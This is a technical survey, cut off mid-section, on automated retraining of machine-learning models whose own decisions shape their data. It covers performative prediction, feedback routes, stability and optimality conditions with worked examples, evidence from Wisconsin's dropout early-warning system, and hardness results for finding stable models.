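# Automatic retraining of models on data their own decisions shaped: when it settles, swings or entrenches errors, and how to oversee it

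## What an automated remediation loop is, and how decisions get into its data

An automated remediation loop is software that monitors a machine-learning model in use, diagnoses a fault, changes the model and redeploys it, with few or no human decisions. The fault may be falling accuracy or unequal treatment of groups of people. The usual change is retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer data.

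Retraining makes sense when the newer data are independent of the model, but in many applications they partly record what the model did. A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, and a video platform measures interest mostly in the videos it chose to show. Researchers call the general phenomenon performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the data or outcomes it is about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, date the field to a 2020 paper, though economists had worried about the problem since the 1920s.

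### From training to retraining

The survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues uses the running example of a bank that wants to automate its lending. The bank has records of past customers, each containing features, such as income and payment history, and an outcome label, which states whether the customer defaulted. Training is a search for the model settings that give the lowest average error on those records, where a formula called the loss function measures each error. Deployment means using the trained model on new applicants. The model computes each applicant's probability of default, and the bank lends if that probability is below a threshold. The probability is a prediction, and the model affects people mostly through the decisions based on its predictions, in this case whether to lend.

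Labels for the new loans arrive late because a borrower may take years to repay or default. Meanwhile the data drift, so applicants and outcomes come to differ from those in the model's training records. Outside drift, such as the change a recession produces, would have happened without the model. Model-caused drift results from the deployed model's predictions or decisions, as when customers work out which payment patterns score well and change theirs. The two can look very similar in the bank's logs, and the standard response to both is to retrain the model.

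### The four stages of the loop

Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, set out a formal framework for such loops. Their complaint was that existing methods retrain whatever the cause of the trouble. Suppose a faulty sensor scrambles 80% of the labels in one batch of data. A model retrained on that batch will be worse than the one it replaces, and doing nothing would have been the better policy. They therefore put a diagnosis between the alarm and the repair, which gives four stages:

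1. **Monitoring.** A statistical test on incoming data produces a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the model has degraded. In their worked example, a model that predicts diabetes, the number is 0.95.
2. **Diagnosis.** The software assigns a probability to each possible cause. Here it gives 95% to bad data, 3% to a changed relation between the features and the disease, and 2% to overfitting (a model that fits the quirks of its training records).
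3. **Adaptation.** A policy, meaning a rule that links causes to actions, proposes repairs. One candidate deletes impossible values, such as an age above 200, and retrains; the other adds combinations of features to the model.
4. **Testing.** The software runs each candidate on new data and deploys the one with the lowest error, in this case the first.

The team built a version that used the language model GPT-4 for diagnosis and adaptation, and tested it on simulated diabetes records. They changed the relation between features and disease and corrupted 5% of the values in three columns. The unchanged model was right 44% of the time, a model retrained on the new data 69%, and the self-healing system 90%. The gain is large, but in every case the best repair was to remove corrupted data, so the experiment covers only one, rather convenient, kind of fault.

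The testing stage deserves an approver's closest attention. Rauba and colleagues test candidates on a "backtesting window", which consists of records that arrive after the shift and before the repaired model goes live. In their mathematics, the distribution of the data depends on the date but not on anything the model does. That is reasonable for a broken sensor but not for a bank, where a candidate may perform best on data gathered under the old model's decisions and then perform quite differently on the data its own decisions produce.

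Commercial products now offer much of this machinery. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) compares eight platforms using their vendors' documentation and describes a longer loop of eight stages, one of which determines whether a person must approve the repair. Products handle approval differently. Databricks' Genie ZeroOps, still in preview in mid-2026, checks a repair against cloned data and applies it once a user approves. ServiceNow's agents investigate faults and carry out repairs through the company's workflow software, while Monte Carlo leaves most repairs to people. Much of what these products fix is data pipeline faults, such as renamed columns and failed jobs. Model problems are one of the six classes of failure that the paper lists.

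### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, so a weather service can compare yesterday's forecast with yesterday's weather, retrain on the difference, and trust the comparison. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that social events are different. He argued that a published economic forecast causes economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast, and concluded that accurate economic forecasting was impossible.

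Some predictions are self-fulfilling. When a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video at the top of the page, which makes the visitor more likely to click. The next training set records the click as a success, even though it was partly due to the placement.

The opposite can happen in medicine, where acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from a patient's age and smoking history. Suppose a doctor acts on the model's warning and the patient stays well. The record now contains a high-risk patient who never fell ill. If the hospital retrains on such records without noting the treatment, the loop will replace a working model with one that rates similar patients as safe. Doctors who trust the new model will treat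 fewer of these patients, and more of them will fall ill.

Self-defeating predictions are often what the user wants. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and if none of those students graduated, the money spent on helping them would have been wasted. For retraining, the direction and size of a prediction's effect on the outcome are what matter. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) summarises both in a feedback coefficient, written *b* here, which is how far the average outcome moves when the prediction moves by one unit. It is zero for the weather, positive for the video and negative for the patient.

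### Five routes from a decision back into the data

The remedy depends on how the decision got into the data, which a single number doesn't show. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted the feedback those papers describe by which part of the process the decision alters. They found five types, all of which can occur at a single bank.

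- **Sampling feedback** alters who turns up. The bank refuses most applicants from one group, others in that group stop applying, and the next pool of applications contains fewer of them.
- **Individual feedback** alters the person. A loan pays for a course that raises the borrower's earnings, and the borrower really is a better risk afterwards.
- **Feature feedback** alters a measurement of the person. The bank grants a loan, the borrower repays it, and the borrower's credit score rises even if their underlying ability to repay is what it always was.
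- **Outcome feedback** alters the result. The bank charges a risky customer a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.
- **Model feedback** alters which cases enter the training set. The bank grants some loans and refuses others, and it observes repayment only for those it granted. Statisticians call these selective labels. Police forces that patrol where a model sends them face the same difficulty, since they record crime mainly where they patrol.

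Outcome feedback and model feedback are easy to confuse. In outcome feedback, the bank's own interest rate helps cause the outcome that the bank records as a label. In model feedback, every recorded label may be accurate, but refused applicants have no label.

Pagan and colleagues then simulated each route separately on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The platform uses each user's past clicks to predict their interest in one item on a scale from 0 to 1. It recommends the item if the prediction exceeds 0.5, and it retrains after every round.

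| Route | What a recommendation does in the simulation | Where the system ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Users who get no recommendation leave; newcomers tend to come from whichever group is larger | The less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | Interest rises in users who get the item and falls in the rest | Interests polarised and the gap between the groups widened |
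| Feature | New clicks update the record of past behaviour | An initial underestimate of one group's interest, by 0.2, disappeared |
| Outcome | A recommendation raises the chance of a click by 20%; withholding it lowers the chance by 20% | Predictions settled about 0.2 above true interest in one group and 0.2 below it in the other |
| Model | Only recommended items yield training data | Error vanished quickly for the more interested group and much later for the other |

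The feature result is surprising because feedback removed a bias. The two groups were equally interested from the start, but the platform's records understated one group's interest. New clicks corrected the records over time because the simulated clicks measured interest accurately. In the outcome simulation, the recommendation itself raised or lowered the clicks, so the same retraining moved the predictions away from what users wanted.

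Under model feedback, the bias also corrected itself eventually, because noise in the records happened to push a few members of the neglected group over the threshold. They then received recommendations, which gave the platform data about them. A designer should not rely on such accidents. These simulations use invented numbers, so they show that feedback can worsen or correct a bias, but not how often either happens on real platforms.

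### Settling, swinging, running away and entrenchment

A retraining loop settles when successive models differ less and less, until retraining changes nothing. It swings when each correction overshoots and the next one reverses it. For example, a navigation service might send everyone down a side road, retrain on the resulting jam, send everyone back to the main road, and retrain on that jam. A loop runs away when each round pushes the model further in the same direction, or in ever wider swings, without settling. The outcome depends largely on how strongly the model's predictions change the data.

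A loop can settle on a bad outcome, as the simulated platform did when it lost most of one group, but an engineer watching a dashboard would probably take the settling for success. Entrenchment means that a loop settles on an error and its own data keep confirming it. Pagan and colleagues discuss a plausible case in speech recognition. If a voice assistant understands non-native speakers badly, they stop using it, and the company then retrains it on recordings of native speakers, for whom it works fine.

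The theory distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. Every model has an induced distribution, the data that its owner would observe after deploying it. A performatively stable model is one that retraining on its own induced data would leave unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when every candidate is scored on its own induced data, and it need not be stable. Stability is fairly easy to check by deploying the model, collecting data, retraining, and seeing whether anything better turns up. Checking optimality requires knowing what would have happened under models that nobody deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they induce never contradict them.

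### How a loop can earn good accuracy with a bad model

So a loop's measured accuracy can be good because its decisions made its predictions look right. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, produced this effect in simulation. They trained a simple regression model on synthetic data, then replaced true outcomes with values drawn around the model's own predictions, as if users had followed its advice, and retrained the model as they went. When every user followed the predictions exactly, the measured error shrank towards zero, though the model had gained no new information about the original outcomes, which the procedure was overwriting. When the replacement values scattered widely around the predictions, the error grew instead, and when only one outcome in ten was replaced, it hardly changed.

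House prices are a less artificial setting. Buyers and sellers consult an algorithm's valuation and agree on prices close to it, and their sales then become its training data. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) presents a mathematical model in which the algorithm's reported confidence and people's reliance on the algorithm increase each other until both are too high.

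Better statistical checks on the predictions do not necessarily help, as Perdomo proves with a deliberately extreme example. The probability of an event follows the published forecast to within one percentage point. If a forecaster picks at random between 50% and a number slightly above it, the event happens about half the time. The forecast is stable and calibrated, meaning that events occur as often as predicted. But it explains none of the variation in the outcome, and its average squared error of about 0.25 is essentially the worst available. Forecasting 0% or 100% would have made the event almost impossible or almost certain, for an error of 0.01.

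That better score comes from steering the outcome, and a low error rate doesn't show whether the steering is desirable. If a hospital predicted heart disease with certainty and somehow caused it, its model would score very well on this measure, and a monitor that tracked only the error rate would raise no alarm. The same monitor would raise a false alarm at a hospital whose patients stayed well because their doctors acted on the model's warning.

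## Judging whether repeated retraining will settle, swing or run away

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in one paper, and Herbert Simon in another, gave a formal answer to Morgenstern's pessimism about economic forecasting. Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts that sway voters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell his argument as a drawing exercise. The bottom of a square shows the forecast, from 0 to 1, and the side shows the outcome it would cause, on the same scale. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal that rises from the bottom left corner, where the outcome equals the forecast. So if outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after everyone has read it.

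An automated loop fits a model to the last batch of data, deploys it, and fits another to the data collected afterwards. These steps don't solve for a stable model directly, so even when one exists, they may lead towards it or away from it.

### A loop small enough to work by hand

Hardt describes a platform that predicts how many minutes visitors will watch a video and gives videos with high predictions a better place on the page. After deployment, the average watch time is *s* + *b* × prediction. Here *s* is the signal, the part that does not depend on the model (roughly, how good the video is), and *b* is the feedback coefficient.

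The platform retrains by choosing the prediction with the smallest average squared error, which is simply the average watch time in the latest data. Hardt adds an optional penalty on large predictions, equal to δ times the square of the prediction. The penalty divides the answer by 1 + δ, so each round follows one rule:

next prediction = (*s* + *b* × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

The table applies this rule to a video with a signal of 10 minutes, starting from a prediction of 0.

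| *b* | δ | Successive predictions | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.3 | Settles near 6.7 after shrinking swings |
| −1 | 0 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Swings for ever |
| −1.2 | 0 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | Swings ever more widely |
| 1.2 | 0 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Runs away |
| 1.2 | 1 | 5, 8, 9.8, 10.9 | Settles at 12.5 |

Unless *b* equals 1 + δ, retraining leaves exactly one prediction unchanged, *s* / (1 + δ − *b*). Each retraining multiplies the distance from this point by *b* / (1 + δ), so the loop converges when the size of *b*, ignoring its sign, is below 1 + δ. If *b* is negative, each prediction falls on the opposite side of the point from the last, which causes the swings.

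The first row is worrying even though the loop settles. The platform predicts 20 minutes, visitors watch for 20 minutes, and retraining returns 20 again, so the model passes every accuracy check. But only 10 of those minutes come from the video's own appeal. The other 10 come from the placement the video got because of the prediction. A platform that paid video makers in proportion to predicted watch time would pay this one twice what the video's own appeal justified.

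The runaway row also needs a caveat, because real outcomes have limits. If the video lasts an hour, the predictions climb through 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7 to 60 and stay there, since nobody can watch for longer. Someone who checked only the latest rounds would mistake this for a loop that had settled.

Swings are easier to fix than runaways. If the software moves only halfway from the old prediction to the retrained one, with *b* = −1.2 and no penalty, the predictions become 5, 4.5 and 4.55, which is the stable value to two decimal places. With *b* = 1.2, they become 5, 10.5 and 16.6 and keep growing. Hardt proves a general version of this result: models that take small, diminishing steps as each new record arrives converge whenever *b* is below 1 + δ, however negative it is. An engineer therefore needs to know the sign of the feedback as well as its size.

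A large enough penalty stops the runaway but leaves the predictions too low. In the last row of the table, the loop settles on a prediction of 12.5 minutes, while visitors watch for 10 + 1.2 × 12.5 = 25. An error monitor would correctly flag this model in every round. Hardt suggests δ = 2*b* as a safe choice for positive feedback, which here means 2.4. With that penalty the loop settles faster, but it predicts about 4.5 minutes when visitors watch for about 15.5.

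### The stability ratio

A real model has many settings, and its decisions may alter who applies, what they report and what happens to them. The 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and three colleagues that founded the field gives the general theorem for this case. The theorem combines three quantities.

The first is the sensitivity of the data to the model, written ε. The sensitivity is ε if, for any two models, the distance between the data distributions they induce when deployed is at most ε times the distance between the models' settings. The distance between distributions is the smallest average distance that records would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, called the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance.

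The other two quantities are properties of the loss function, which the engineers choose. Each record pulls the model's settings in the direction that would reduce the error on that record. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much this pull changes when the record changes by one unit. The curvature, γ, measures how strongly a data set pulls the settings back toward the best ones for that data. At a distance D from the best settings, the average pull back is at least γ × D.

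The stability ratio is ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and each retraining cuts the distance to it to at most ρ times what it was. The proof that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give is short enough to follow in words:

1. Take two models whose settings are a distance d apart. Their induced data differ by at most εd.
2. The average pull on any given settings therefore differs between the two data sets by at most βεd.
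3. Retrain on each data set. The second retrained model is the best fit to the second data set, so the average pull on it there is zero. On the first data set, the pull on it is at most βεd.
4. By the definition of curvature, that pull is also at least γ times the distance between the two retrained models. That distance is therefore at most εβd/γ, or ρd.

Retraining thus brings any two models closer together, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged. Any other model's distance from it is therefore at most ρ times the original distance after one round of retraining, ρ² times after two, and so on.

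For the watch-time loop, the sensitivity is |*b*| if the prediction shifts the average without changing the scatter around it. The smoothness is 2 and the curvature is 2(1 + δ), so the ratio is |*b*|/(1 + δ), which gives the same condition for convergence as the calculation by hand. The penalty lowers this ratio by raising the curvature without changing the sensitivity.

Even when ρ is below 1, its size affects how long retraining takes to settle. At ρ = 0.5, seven retrainings are enough to bring the gap below 1% of its original size. At ρ = 0.9, it can take 44. For a lender that retrains monthly, that is nearly four years, and the environment would have to stay the same throughout.

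The theorem also assumes that each retraining finds the best fit to unlimited data. *The Reflexivity Threshold* by Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) covers retraining that misses its target by a small amount each time. These misses can add up to a final error as large as one miss divided by 1 − ρ. That is twice a single miss at ρ = 0.5 and ten times at ρ = 0.9, so a loop close to the threshold may keep shifting without ever visibly settling.

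Perdomo and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a credit-scoring simulation. They trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on real credit records to predict default. Simulated applicants then altered some of their features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. The easier the alterations were, the higher the sensitivity. The retrained models converged within a few rounds at low sensitivity and diverged at high sensitivity. Because the applicants' reactions followed an invented formula, the simulation doesn't measure how sensitive real applicants are.

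### What the ratio leaves out

If ρ is above 1, the guarantee no longer holds, but the loop may still settle. The sensitivity is a worst case over every pair of possible models, including many that nobody would deploy, and the loop may behave well on the models it actually produces. Perdomo and colleagues showed that none of the theorem's three conditions can be dropped. Curvature, perhaps the surprising one, matters because when the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, a change in settings may gain less accuracy on the current data than it loses by shifting the data.

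An engineer can work out β and γ from the loss function. Sensitivity is much harder to work out, because the logs contain data only from deployed models. The sizes of successive model changes provide a partial check. If ρ is below 1, each change must be smaller than the one before it, so a second change larger than the first is evidence that ρ exceeds 1, unless noise or outside drift caused it. A few shrinking changes don't establish that ρ is below 1, because sensitivity may be higher for models the loop has yet to reach.

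The assumption of limited sensitivity is often wrong. Farina and Perdomo (2026) call it "patently false in practice" in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, because decisions made at a cut-off cause abrupt changes in the data. They add that a single stable model can be computationally hard to find when deployed models strongly influence the data.

In the basic theory, the environment also has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, people are assumed to react to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. This describes lending poorly, because someone the bank refused under last year's model may still be worse off when this year's model assesses them. Later work extends the convergence results to environments that respond gradually, but it uses a broader measure of sensitivity that an engineer would again have to estimate.

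Neural networks pose another difficulty because their loss usually lacks the required curvature in the network's internal settings. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the assumption about how the data respond, and proves that retraining can converge even when the loss isn't convex (bowl-shaped) in those settings. It uses the loss's curvature in the predictions instead. For squared error, that curvature is the same whether a straight line or a network with a billion settings produced the predictions.

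Finally, the ratio covers one model at a time. Suppose two lenders serve the same town, and each lender's data move by 0.6 for every unit its own prediction moves. Alone, each loop has a ratio of 0.6 and settles. But if each lender's data also move by 0.6 for every unit the other's prediction moves, and both retrain together from 0 with a signal of 10, their predictions go 10, 22, 36.4, as in the runaway row of the table.

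Mahrous and Di Pietro derive the general condition for convergence from a grid in which each cell records how far deploying one model can move the next version of another. From the grid they calculate the largest factor by which feedback can grow in the long run as it passes among the models. If this factor is below 1, simultaneous retraining converges to a single equilibrium. With only one model, the factor is ρ.

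The grid can be more informative than a single total. Suppose four firms form a ring in which each affects only the next, with a strength of 0.8. An earlier test, which lumps all the influences together, gives 1.6 and so can't show that the system will settle. The grid gives 0.8, so the system settles.

Above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems in which losses keep mounting for a long time under any retraining rule, if each model learns only from its own local information. They also cite a 2023 result by Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu that sufficiently aggressive updating can produce chaos, in which tiny initial differences lead to quite different paths. A bank would find these results hard to apply because half the cells it needs describe its competitors.

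### Estimating the feedback from three successive models

In Hardt's model, an engineer can calculate *b* from three successive versions of the model, without waiting for the loop to settle. For example, the last row of the table starts 0, 5, 8 with δ = 1. The second change, 3, is 0.6 times the first, 5. Multiplying 0.6 by 1 + δ, which is 2, gives *b* = 1.2.

The same three numbers also give the signal: subtracting 0.6 times the first prediction from the second leaves 5, and multiplying that by 2 gives 10. This helps whoever has to approve the loop, because it separates what the video would achieve on its own from what the model adds. For the loop with *b* = 0.5 and no penalty, the predictions 0, 10 and 15 are enough to work out that the signal is 10 and that the loop is heading for 20. Hardt notes that the engineer could then stop retraining and jump straight to the stable point.

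That jump isn't always sensible. With *b* = 1.2 and no penalty, the formula for the stable point gives 10 / (1 − 1.2) = −50. This is algebraically correct, since a prediction of −50 would produce an average outcome of 10 − 60 = −50, but visitors can't watch a video for a negative number of minutes.

Noise is a more common problem. Hardt's formula assumes that each model fits unlimited data perfectly. Suppose the third prediction in the series 0, 5, 8 could be off by half a minute in either direction. The estimate of *b* then ranges from 1.0 to 1.4. Two rounds later, the predictions are 8, 9.8 and 10.9. The changes are smaller, so the same error widens the range to about 0.6 to 1.8. It is therefore best to measure feedback early, while the predictions are still changing a lot.

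More data would reduce the noise but would not correct for outside drift. For example, a weather service's forecasts have no effect on the temperature. If the temperature falls in autumn from 20 degrees to 18 and then 16, the service's retrained predictions follow. Both changes are −2, so their ratio is 1, and the formula gives a feedback coefficient of 1 when the true value is zero.

Drift can also hide feedback, or make a safe loop look dangerous. Return to the video with *b* = 0.5 and no penalty, and suppose that its signal changes after the first retraining:

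- If the signal rises from 10 to 18, perhaps because the video's subject is suddenly in the news, the predictions go 0, 10, 23. The ratio of the changes is 1.3, which looks like a runaway.
- If the signal falls from 10 to 5, the predictions go 0, 10, 10. The ratio is 0, and the feedback seems to have vanished.

According to Hardt's formula, when the environment varies, the second change equals the feedback's contribution plus any change in the signal, plus a further term if the feedback coefficient has also changed. Three successive models aren't enough to separate these terms, so the estimate is trustworthy only if the engineer has independent reason to think that the environment stayed the same across both retrainings.

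### Stable and optimal models

Even a perfect estimate of the stable point does not establish whether the model there is a good one, because the performatively optimal model can be different.

Suppose a platform predicts the chance that a visitor clicks on a video. When it predicts 50%, the true chance is 60%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true chance by 0.3 points. Retraining settles at 64.3%, where the prediction equals the true chance. The average squared error of that prediction is 0.230.

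If the platform predicts 75% instead, the true chance of a click rises only to 67.5%, so the prediction is too high. Yet the average squared error falls to 0.225, because clicks have become slightly more certain and therefore easier to predict. No other prediction gives a lower error, but this one isn't stable. A model retrained on the new data would predict 67.5%, and further retraining would bring the prediction back to 64.3%.

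Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to lower error, which they call learning (fitting current data better) and steering (changing the data so they are easier to fit). An offline test on existing data measures only learning. In this example, testing the 75% prediction on data gathered under the stable model would show an error of 0.241, worse than the current model's 0.230, so the software would reject it. Its error would fall to 0.225 only after deployment.

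Perdomo and colleagues proved that the gap between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the error on the stable model's data by at least γ/2 times the square of the gap. The move also shifts the data, which can lower the error by at most Lε times the gap. Since the optimal model can't end up worse overall, the reduction must be at least as large as the increase, which is possible only if the gap is at most 2Lε/γ.

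In the click example L is 1, ε is 0.3 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.3, or 30 percentage points. The true gap is about 11 points. A stable model is also close to optimal when its influence is weak, so few engineers would need to look further. When influence is strong, the bound is too loose to be useful. It does not rule out cases like the forecaster in the previous section, whose stable forecast had an error of 0.25 when 0.01 was possible.

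Kehrenberg and colleagues think the optimal model is usually the better target, but it is much harder to find. The error each model would have on the data it induces can have several low points, even with simple losses and shifts, so small improvements may lead to the wrong one. A thorough search means deploying some poor models on real people to see how they react.

Even a successful search for the lowest error may produce a model that steers people's behavior. In the click example, the platform gets its lowest error by overstating the forecast so that more people click.

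An optimal model doesn't necessarily recover the signal either. The watch-time loop that settles at 20 is stable, but its prediction is twice the signal. That prediction is also optimal if the scatter stays the same, because it matches the average outcome exactly and no other prediction would have a lower error on the data it produced.

### Does strong feedback have to run away?

Hardt argues that retraining tends to find the signal, even a weak one, whereas critics of predictive policing and recommendation systems have warned that feedback will amplify whatever a model starts with. Suppose a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item, which is determined by the current prediction, and 10% on the item's quality. Each round of retraining then sets the new prediction to 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × current prediction. The only prediction this rule leaves unchanged is one equal to the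 quality. Predictions move toward that value because the weight of the initial prediction shrinks by a tenth each round, while quality is added again every time.

When feedback is stronger, the engineer can still make the predictions settle by adding a large enough penalty. They settle at the wrong level, but if feedback is equally strong for every item, they are all wrong by the same factor and the items keep their proper order. A platform that needs only the correct order can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that the order then converges to the signal's order under positive feedback of any strength, though more slowly as the feedback grows.

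This is a real answer to the claim that strong feedback must end in runaway. It is also a set of proofs about a mathematical model, and several of the assumptions would be hard to satisfy at a bank:

- The average outcome has to respond to the prediction in a straight line. For yes-or-no outcomes, Hardt shows that a straight line in the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of an event divided by the chance of its absence) will also do.
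- Every kind of case must keep appearing in the data with its outcome. The mix may change as much as it likes, but a lender that refuses all applicants of one type has no repayment data on them, and retraining has no signal to find.
- The signal has to hold still, or at least settle down. If it keeps moving, the loop still forgets where it started, but it follows a moving target and need never reach a single stable model.

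Retraining can also take a long time to settle. In the 90% example, the predictions need 22 rounds to lose nine-tenths of their initial error, and the platform makes decisions with the faulty predictions throughout.

Keeping the right order also depends on feedback being equally strong for every item, an assumption that Hardt's extension of the model relaxes. Suppose one video has a signal of 10 minutes and a feedback coefficient of 0.2, while another has a signal of 8 minutes and a coefficient of 0.6, perhaps because its audience clicks on whatever is at the top of the page. Without a penalty, the first settles at 12.5 minutes and the second at 20. The worse video therefore ranks first, even though both loops are stable and both predictions are accurate.

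The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. Suppose two groups of borrowers have the same signal, a default rate of 10%, but one has smaller savings. Higher interest rates for risky borrowers cause more defaults in that group, so its feedback coefficient is 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the other. Retraining settles on a default rate of 25% for the group with smaller savings and 12.5% for the other. The bank's records would then show the first group defaulting twice as often as the second, and a model trained on those records would predict this correctly.

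## Choosing what to retrain on and how often to deploy

When decisions depend on a cut-off, the stability ratio's assumption of limited sensitivity can fail, because a small change that moves a prediction across the cut-off may completely change what happens next.

Suppose a school makes a single prediction of the chance of graduating for a group of identical students. If the prediction is one half or less, the school gives them extra help and they all graduate (an outcome of 1). If it is above one half, the school does nothing and they all drop out (an outcome of 0). The 2020 paper that founded the field used the same rule, without the school example, to show how retraining can fail.

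Suppose the school starts with a prediction of 0 and retrains on only the latest data. It helps the students, they graduate, and the new model predicts 1. The school then stops helping, the next students drop out, and the next model predicts 0. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, with a squared error of 1 in every round, the worst possible. No stable model exists, because students graduate (outcome 1) after any prediction up to one half and drop out (outcome 0) after any prediction above it.

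If the school instead retrains on all its accumulated data, each prediction is the average of all past outcomes. The predictions are then 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7. From the third prediction on, every second one is exactly 1/2, and the others fall towards it. The table compares this with two compromises.

| Data used for retraining | Predictions in the long run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
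| Latest round only | 0, 1, repeating | 1 |
| Last two rounds, weighted equally | 1/2, 1/2, 1, repeating | 0.5 |
| All rounds, with weights that halve at each step back | 1/3, 2/3, repeating | 0.44 |
| All rounds, weighted equally | 1/2 and values ever closer to it from above | Approaches 0.25 |

With the halving weights, each retraining moves the prediction halfway from its old value to the retrained one. That was enough to stop the swings in the watch-time loop, but here it only narrows them, because the outcome jumps by a full unit however close the prediction is to the cut-off. To stop the swings, the steps have to shrink from round to round. Equal weighting shrinks them automatically, because the hundredth round can move the average by at most a hundredth of a unit.

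No fixed prediction has an error below 0.25 in this example, so training on the accumulated data gives the lowest possible error. But half the students still get no help. A school that predicted 0 every year would have the worst possible error, but all of its students would graduate.

### How large is the jump in a real school system?

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin as a real case of such a jump. They write that students above the cut-off are far less likely to graduate than those just below it, using the mathematical symbol for "much less than", but the original study's conclusions are much more cautious.

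Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scored the state's middle-school students from 2012 to 2023. It sorted them into low, moderate and high risk by comparing each student's predicted chance of graduating on time, plus or minus a margin of about 0.03, with a cut-off of 0.785. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared students whose scores, after adjusting for the margin, fell within 0.01 of the cut-off on either side. These students are nearly alike except for their label, so a gap in their graduation rates is probably an effect of the label.

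The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate label (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6, p = 0.17). The moderate label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low one (interval −2.7 to 7.1). The best guess is a modest increase, but the data are also compatible with no increase. Perdomo and colleagues state this caution plainly, but the later theory papers leave it out.

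One possible reason for a weak effect is that schools did little with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not prescribe how schools should act on them and collected no systematic data on the help that followed.

A large jump for individuals at the cut-off need not cause a jump in the data as a whole. In the imaginary school, every student has the same prediction, so they all cross the cut-off together. Real students' scores vary, so a small change in the model moves only those near the cut-off across it. In Wisconsin, 1,888 of the roughly 215,000 students in the four cohorts with known outcomes were within 0.01 of the high-risk cut-off. If a new model raised every score by 0.01, about half of those 1,888 would lose the high-risk label. If that lowered each one's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, the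 state's graduation rate would fall by about 0.02 percentage points. This gives a feedback coefficient of around −0.02, or −0.05 at the top of the confidence interval, which is far too weak to cause swings.

So Wisconsin is poor evidence that cut-offs make retraining unstable in practice. The risk is greater when many cases share a score, as when a navigation service sends all its drivers down one road or a lender sorts applicants into a few coarse grades. An engineer can check for this risk by counting the cases close to the cut-off.

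### Why a single stable model may be out of reach

Even without a cut-off, strong feedback can make a stable model impractical to find. Such a model exists when the data respond smoothly and the settings have fixed limits, even if ρ is well above 1.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the search is PPAD-hard once ρ exceeds 1 by a fixed amount. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would also solve every problem in the class quickly. The result holds even when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly to the model.

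A one-line formula gave the stable point of the watch-time loop, but it put no limits on the prediction. When a model has many settings, each with a lower and an upper limit, finding the stable point requires working out which settings end up at a limit. Each setting can be at the bottom, at the top or in between, so every additional setting triples the number of combinations.

Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that for any method that learns only by submitting a model and seeing what retraining returns, the number of retrainings needed can grow exponentially with the number of settings, however the retraining is scheduled. They do give a fast method for loops in which ρ barely exceeds 1.

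These worst-case results show that probably no fast method works for every loop, though a particular lender's loop may be easy to solve. A larger penalty on the settings would bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can remove the desirable stable models, much as the penalty in the watch-time loop left the predictions too low.

### Stable mixtures of models

One way to avoid both problems is to deploy a mixture of models instead of a single model. A mixture is a list of models, each with a probability, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one model at random for every prediction. The mixture is stable within a tolerance ε if, on the data it produced, no single model would have had an average error more than ε below the mixture's.

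In the imaginary school, an even mix of 0.5 and 0.51 nearly meets this standard. Half the students get help and graduate, and the other half drop out. The best single prediction for those data is 0.5, with an error of 0.25, and the mixture's error is 0.255. Replacing 0.51 with a value closer to 0.5 can make the gap between the two errors arbitrarily small, but never zero.

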